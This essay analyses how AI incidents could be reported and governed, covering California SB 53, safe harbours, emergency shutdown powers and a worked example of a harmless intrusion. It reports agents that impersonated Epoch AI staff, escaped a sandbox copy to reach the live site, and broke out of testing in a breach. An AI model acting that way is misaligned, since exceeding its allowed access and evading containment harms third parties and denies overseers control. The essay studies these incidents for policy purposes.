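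The choice between learning and accountability affects most of the other choices. People report their own mistakes more readily if they won't be punished, but accountability depends on penalties, so few systems manage both. American aviation separates the two by letting pilots and other staff send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975.

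The railway regulator copied this scheme, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers may behave more like the railways. They compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost none. Several leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how they use the agreement.

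Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, while GovAI wants compulsory reports. The railway example supports compulsory reporting. But a compulsory system needs a much clearer definition of a near miss, since a company can be fined for getting it wrong. It could also add to the problem of overlapping rules. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

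### Rules that wait for confirmed harm

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined the rules that decide which incidents need a wider response. They applied eight criteria of their own to ten documented incidents. Under those criteria, five incidents needed international coordination, two needed an alert and three needed no international response.

In one of the alerts, security researchers got into an exposed database on a platform for AI agents in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The incident met the near-miss criterion, but it would not have qualified under a rule based on harm because little harm followed.

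Gomez and colleagues' main criticism of the EU AI Act and SB 53 is that both mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed, even when the developer has no way of seeing that harm. Suppose a chatbot gives a user real help with a biological weapon. The developer has the conversation but doesn't know what the user did next. Doctors might later see the victims without knowing that a chatbot was involved. Nobody can connect the conversation to the victims, so the duty to report may never apply.

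They would escalate before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. Public health already works this way. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

The test is fairly weak because the same researchers wrote the criteria and judged the incidents. They also discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. This points to a difficulty in their approach, because in the first days of a real weapons case, investigators may not know whether AI was involved.

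Even a well-drafted threshold does nothing about organisations the law doesn't cover. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a small testing company, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, the agents searched the live website of the research group Epoch AI for answers and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, they recognised it as a copy and twice returned to the real site. Both organisations published accounts, though no regulator required it. Neely thinks regulation usually develops this way, with private bodies building up a safety record that governments later write into law. He concedes that two reports are limited evidence. Both organisations also stood to improve their reputations by being open, which will not be true of every company.

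Freely available models are harder still to cover. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that such models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. If someone released such a worm, a frontier developer might have nothing to report.

### Lawsuits and safe harbours

Experience in other industries supports Hoefer's concern that people could use candid reports to sue the company. Wei and Heim list fear of liability among the most common reasons people and companies don't report incidents. Firms that expect a lawsuit may also keep fewer records, which would make even compulsory reports less useful. This is a good reason for GovAI's proposal to specify what developers must preserve.

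The usual way to encourage companies to report incidents is a safe harbour. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Some evidence suggests that this kind of protection works. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour, but aviation's experience also suggests that protection encourages reporting.

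Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes how President Trump's Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This leniency would not stop private lawsuits. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, according to bill text that the law firm Sidley reproduces. Journalists therefore can't get the reports through those requests, but the reports might still be used in court.

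A broad safe harbour would let a reckless company escape the consequences by confessing quickly, whereas one that protected only the report would still let a victim sue over the event using other evidence. Legislators could combine the narrower protection with heavy penalties for concealment, so that hiding an incident would be riskier than reporting it. The fines against Cruise for withholding information show that officials can enforce such penalties. Nobody knows yet whether the protection would persuade AI companies to report, and GovAI sensibly suggests a pilot.

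### Emergency powers with conditions set in advance

Reports are of limited use if officials can't act on them. The second route is to give an agency the power to demand information, inspect a developer or suspend a model, and to decide in advance when it may use each power.

Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, sets out the most detailed version. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", arguing through specific claims, each with evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable threat. For instance, a developer might claim that the model can't help a technically skilled person without security training to find and exploit software flaws. It could support this with an experiment in which such people did no better with the model than without it.

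Any event that weakens one of the claims would then count as an incident. If the developer later found a user getting this kind of help, it would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if no attack had succeeded. The agency could coordinate an emergency response. Afterwards it could investigate the cause, with access to documents and the model, and order all relevant developers to improve their security and safety procedures.

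Ortega borrows this idea from other dangerous industries. In 2024, an American nuclear utility had to notify its regulator that a secondary containment system had not worked for eight hours, even though there was no sign of a meltdown.

The proposal ties the reporting threshold to the company's own promises, so nobody has to argue about whether an event "could plausibly" have led to disaster. But it also rewards companies for promising as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency could review each case before release to make sure it contains at least the broad claims. He leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim and how the rules would apply to models that anyone can download. A more serious gap, which became visible only in 2026, is that the regime covers systems that are already public, while the Hugging Face breach happened during testing.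 Ortega mentions that developers could also write such cases for internal use, which looks essential after the past year.

In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, the California governor's office proposes letting the state order an immediate shutdown of AI models in an emergency. The state would also set baseline standards, require independent testing from training to deployment, widen incident reporting, and be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. None of these recommendations is law.

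Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises the practical problem that authorising a shutdown in law is not enough. Officials also need to know what evidence justifies a shutdown and who may order it, and someone has to have tested whether it works. Gomez and colleagues' list of events that need immediate escalation would be a reasonable starting point. The events are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer.

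Stronger powers should require stronger evidence, though. Answering a demand for documents takes a company some staff time, so suspicion should be enough to justify one. A shutdown cuts off every customer, possibly including hospitals, so it should require evidence that the danger is continuing. Smaller steps also help, as when California halved Cruise's fleet before suspending its permit. A proposed California ballot measure has limits of this kind. As the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO) describes it, a new commission could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, but could delay a company's planned expansion of AI capabilities only in limited circumstances and within fixed time limits.

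Limits on officials' powers also protect companies from officials who use those powers for other purposes. When the Commerce Department restricted two Claude models in June 2026, observers disagreed about whether the reason was security or Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Published conditions for such restrictions would have made the reason easier to judge.

A shutdown order works only while the developer controls every copy of the weights, so it fails if someone has already stolen them or the developer has released them. Officials would therefore have to use it early, when they have the least evidence.

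### Drafting before the window opens

The third route is to have a bill ready for when politicians suddenly want to act. Advocates write the bill, find sponsors and settle disagreements among their allies in advance.

In California, for example, the AI safety recommendations of autumn 2026 would probably have taken longer if nobody had already worked out the ideas for SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. On 18 September, about two months after the Hugging Face breach, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules. The order revived parts of SB 1047, including the "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations followed two months later.

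Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes several safety groups praising the recommendations and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promising to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, notes that support also comes from within the industry, where OpenAI has backed compulsory independent verification in the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives.

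Legislation is slow even with a drafted bill and a coalition behind it. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass. To take effect sooner, a bill generally needs an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

Legislators who act quickly may write a law that addresses the last incident but does not cover the next one. A law modelled closely on the Hugging Face breach would cover large developers whose agents escape from tests, but not a worm built on a freely available model or a person who uses a chatbot to plan an attack. Singh adds that the popular description of agents "going rogue" blames their autonomy and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the test conditions. Legislators who accept that description may demand stronger containment during tests without asking what the company told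 the agents to do in them.

Drafters can reduce this risk by testing their text against very different incidents before a vote, much as Gomez and colleagues did with reporting criteria. Checking SB 53 against a case in which an AI agent breaks into a company without injuring anyone would quickly have revealed the gap.

California's new recommendations go beyond the last incident by including a cap on recursive self-improvement, although the breaches were not caused by a model that designed its own successor. The cap may reflect foresight, or reformers may have added an existing aim to a popular bill, as Senator Kefauver's allies did with the requirement to prove that drugs work. That requirement turned out well, but the possibility that the cap was added the same way is a reason to judge it on its own merits.

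### How far privacy and consumer law can reach

Privacy and consumer regulators already have staff, legal powers and experience with technology companies. The fourth route is to use ordinary cases to expand all three, in the hope that these regulators can also deal with frontier risks.

The best evidence for this comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari (2023), which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1 percent on average in US states that required companies to report breaches to the state attorney general. Companies may have become more careful because they expected to have to report. The details of the law also mattered. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

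An ordinary reporting duty can therefore improve security, which should make a model's weights harder to steal. It is less clear that these laws would cover the theft itself or the other two risks that worry people most.

| Risk | Privacy law | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights | Applies if the thieves also took personal data, and arguably if the weights can reproduce such data | Applies if the company misled customers about its security |
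| Loss of control | Applies if the agent obtained personal data | Applies if the company misled customers about its safeguards |
| Help with weapons | Rarely applies | Applies if the company falsely claimed that the model would refuse; otherwise doubtful |

Whether privacy law applies depends on whose data was involved, which has little to do with how dangerous the event was. An agent may violate it by reading a customer list but not by copying itself to an outside server. Consumer law depends mostly on what the company told its customers. That gives regulators leverage over developers that make strong safety claims, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to say less. The FTC could argue that a dangerous model is unfair even if the company made no false statement, but its Rytr decision suggests that it currently wants evidence of actual harm.

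The expertise may not carry over either. An official who has spent years on privacy notices knows how to get documents out of a reluctant company, but judging whether a model gives real help with a pathogen takes biologists and people who can test models. IAPS proposes that governments fund this capacity directly as part of a reporting scheme. Building it through ordinary cases is slower but needs no new law.

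### What California can do now

California can get more out of SB 53 without new legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the existing law, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules by having companies disclose how they manage risks and having the state check those disclosures.

The most urgent decisions for officials include which companies the law covers, how detailed each company's safety framework has to be, and how to sort incident reports by importance. Singer and colleagues expect these early choices to shape how California manages risks for years. That seems right, since a regulator that accepts a vague framework at first will find it hard to reject the same framework later.

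The weak part of SB 53 is how compliance is checked. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Two laws that Newsom signed more recently help only a little, because neither requires developers to hire an auditor. As Moses explains, SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors, with criteria due by 1 May 2027, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029.

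Singer and colleagues agree that California should go beyond SB 53. They want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the expert group behind SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic, so the report is not an outside assessment of the law. Its emphasis on implementation is still useful because the state can act on much of it in early 2027, before any new bill could pass.

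### One harmless intrusion, followed for a year

The table applies each route to the agent that entered another company's server and caused no loss. Day one is when the developer discovers the intrusion, which may be weeks after it happened. The table uses a version of the second route that covers testing.

| Route | First day | First month | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California law today | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Perhaps a mention in a summary of risks from internal use |
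| Reporting of small events | Preserve the logs and send a short notice | Full report, with an outside investigation if the event is serious enough | Proof that the developer fixed the fault, and lessons for other developers |
| Emergency powers | Notify the agency, which checks whether the agent is contained | The agency examines the logs and the model | Binding changes for all relevant developers |
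| A prepared law | Nothing | Sponsors present the draft | The bill may pass but would not normally be in force |
| Privacy and consumer law | Check whether the agent read personal data | Breach notices if it did, and perhaps questions from a regulator | Perhaps a deception case |

European law might require a report where California's does not. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the AI Act required a report of the Hugging Face breach, but warns that it may not require one for future incidents.

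On the first day, the agency most urgently needs to know whether the agent is still active or has left anything behind, such as a copy of itself or a stolen password. If either is true, the agency may need to act within hours. If the developer has stopped the agent and can prove it, severe harm is no longer likely and a suspension would be hard to justify. The short notice is still useful in that case, because the agency can warn the company whose server the agent entered. Wei and Heim suggest this kind of phased reporting for severe incidents, with a quick first notice and details later.

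During the first month, investigators would look for the cause, which might be a badly configured network or an instruction never to give up, like the one Trajectory gave its agents. A safe harbour matters most at this stage because the engineers who wrote the instruction are the people who can explain it.

Reporting becomes more useful as reports accumulate over the year. One harmless intrusion proves little, but if three developers report the same fault, the agency can require all of them to fix it before an agent gains access to something more important than a few files.

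A prepared bill would come too late for this case. If the intrusion happened in July 2027, sponsors would normally introduce the bill in January 2028, the governor could sign it that September, and it would take effect in January 2029, about eighteen months after the intrusion. Privacy and consumer law would probably require nothing if the files contained no personal data and the developer had told its customers nothing false.
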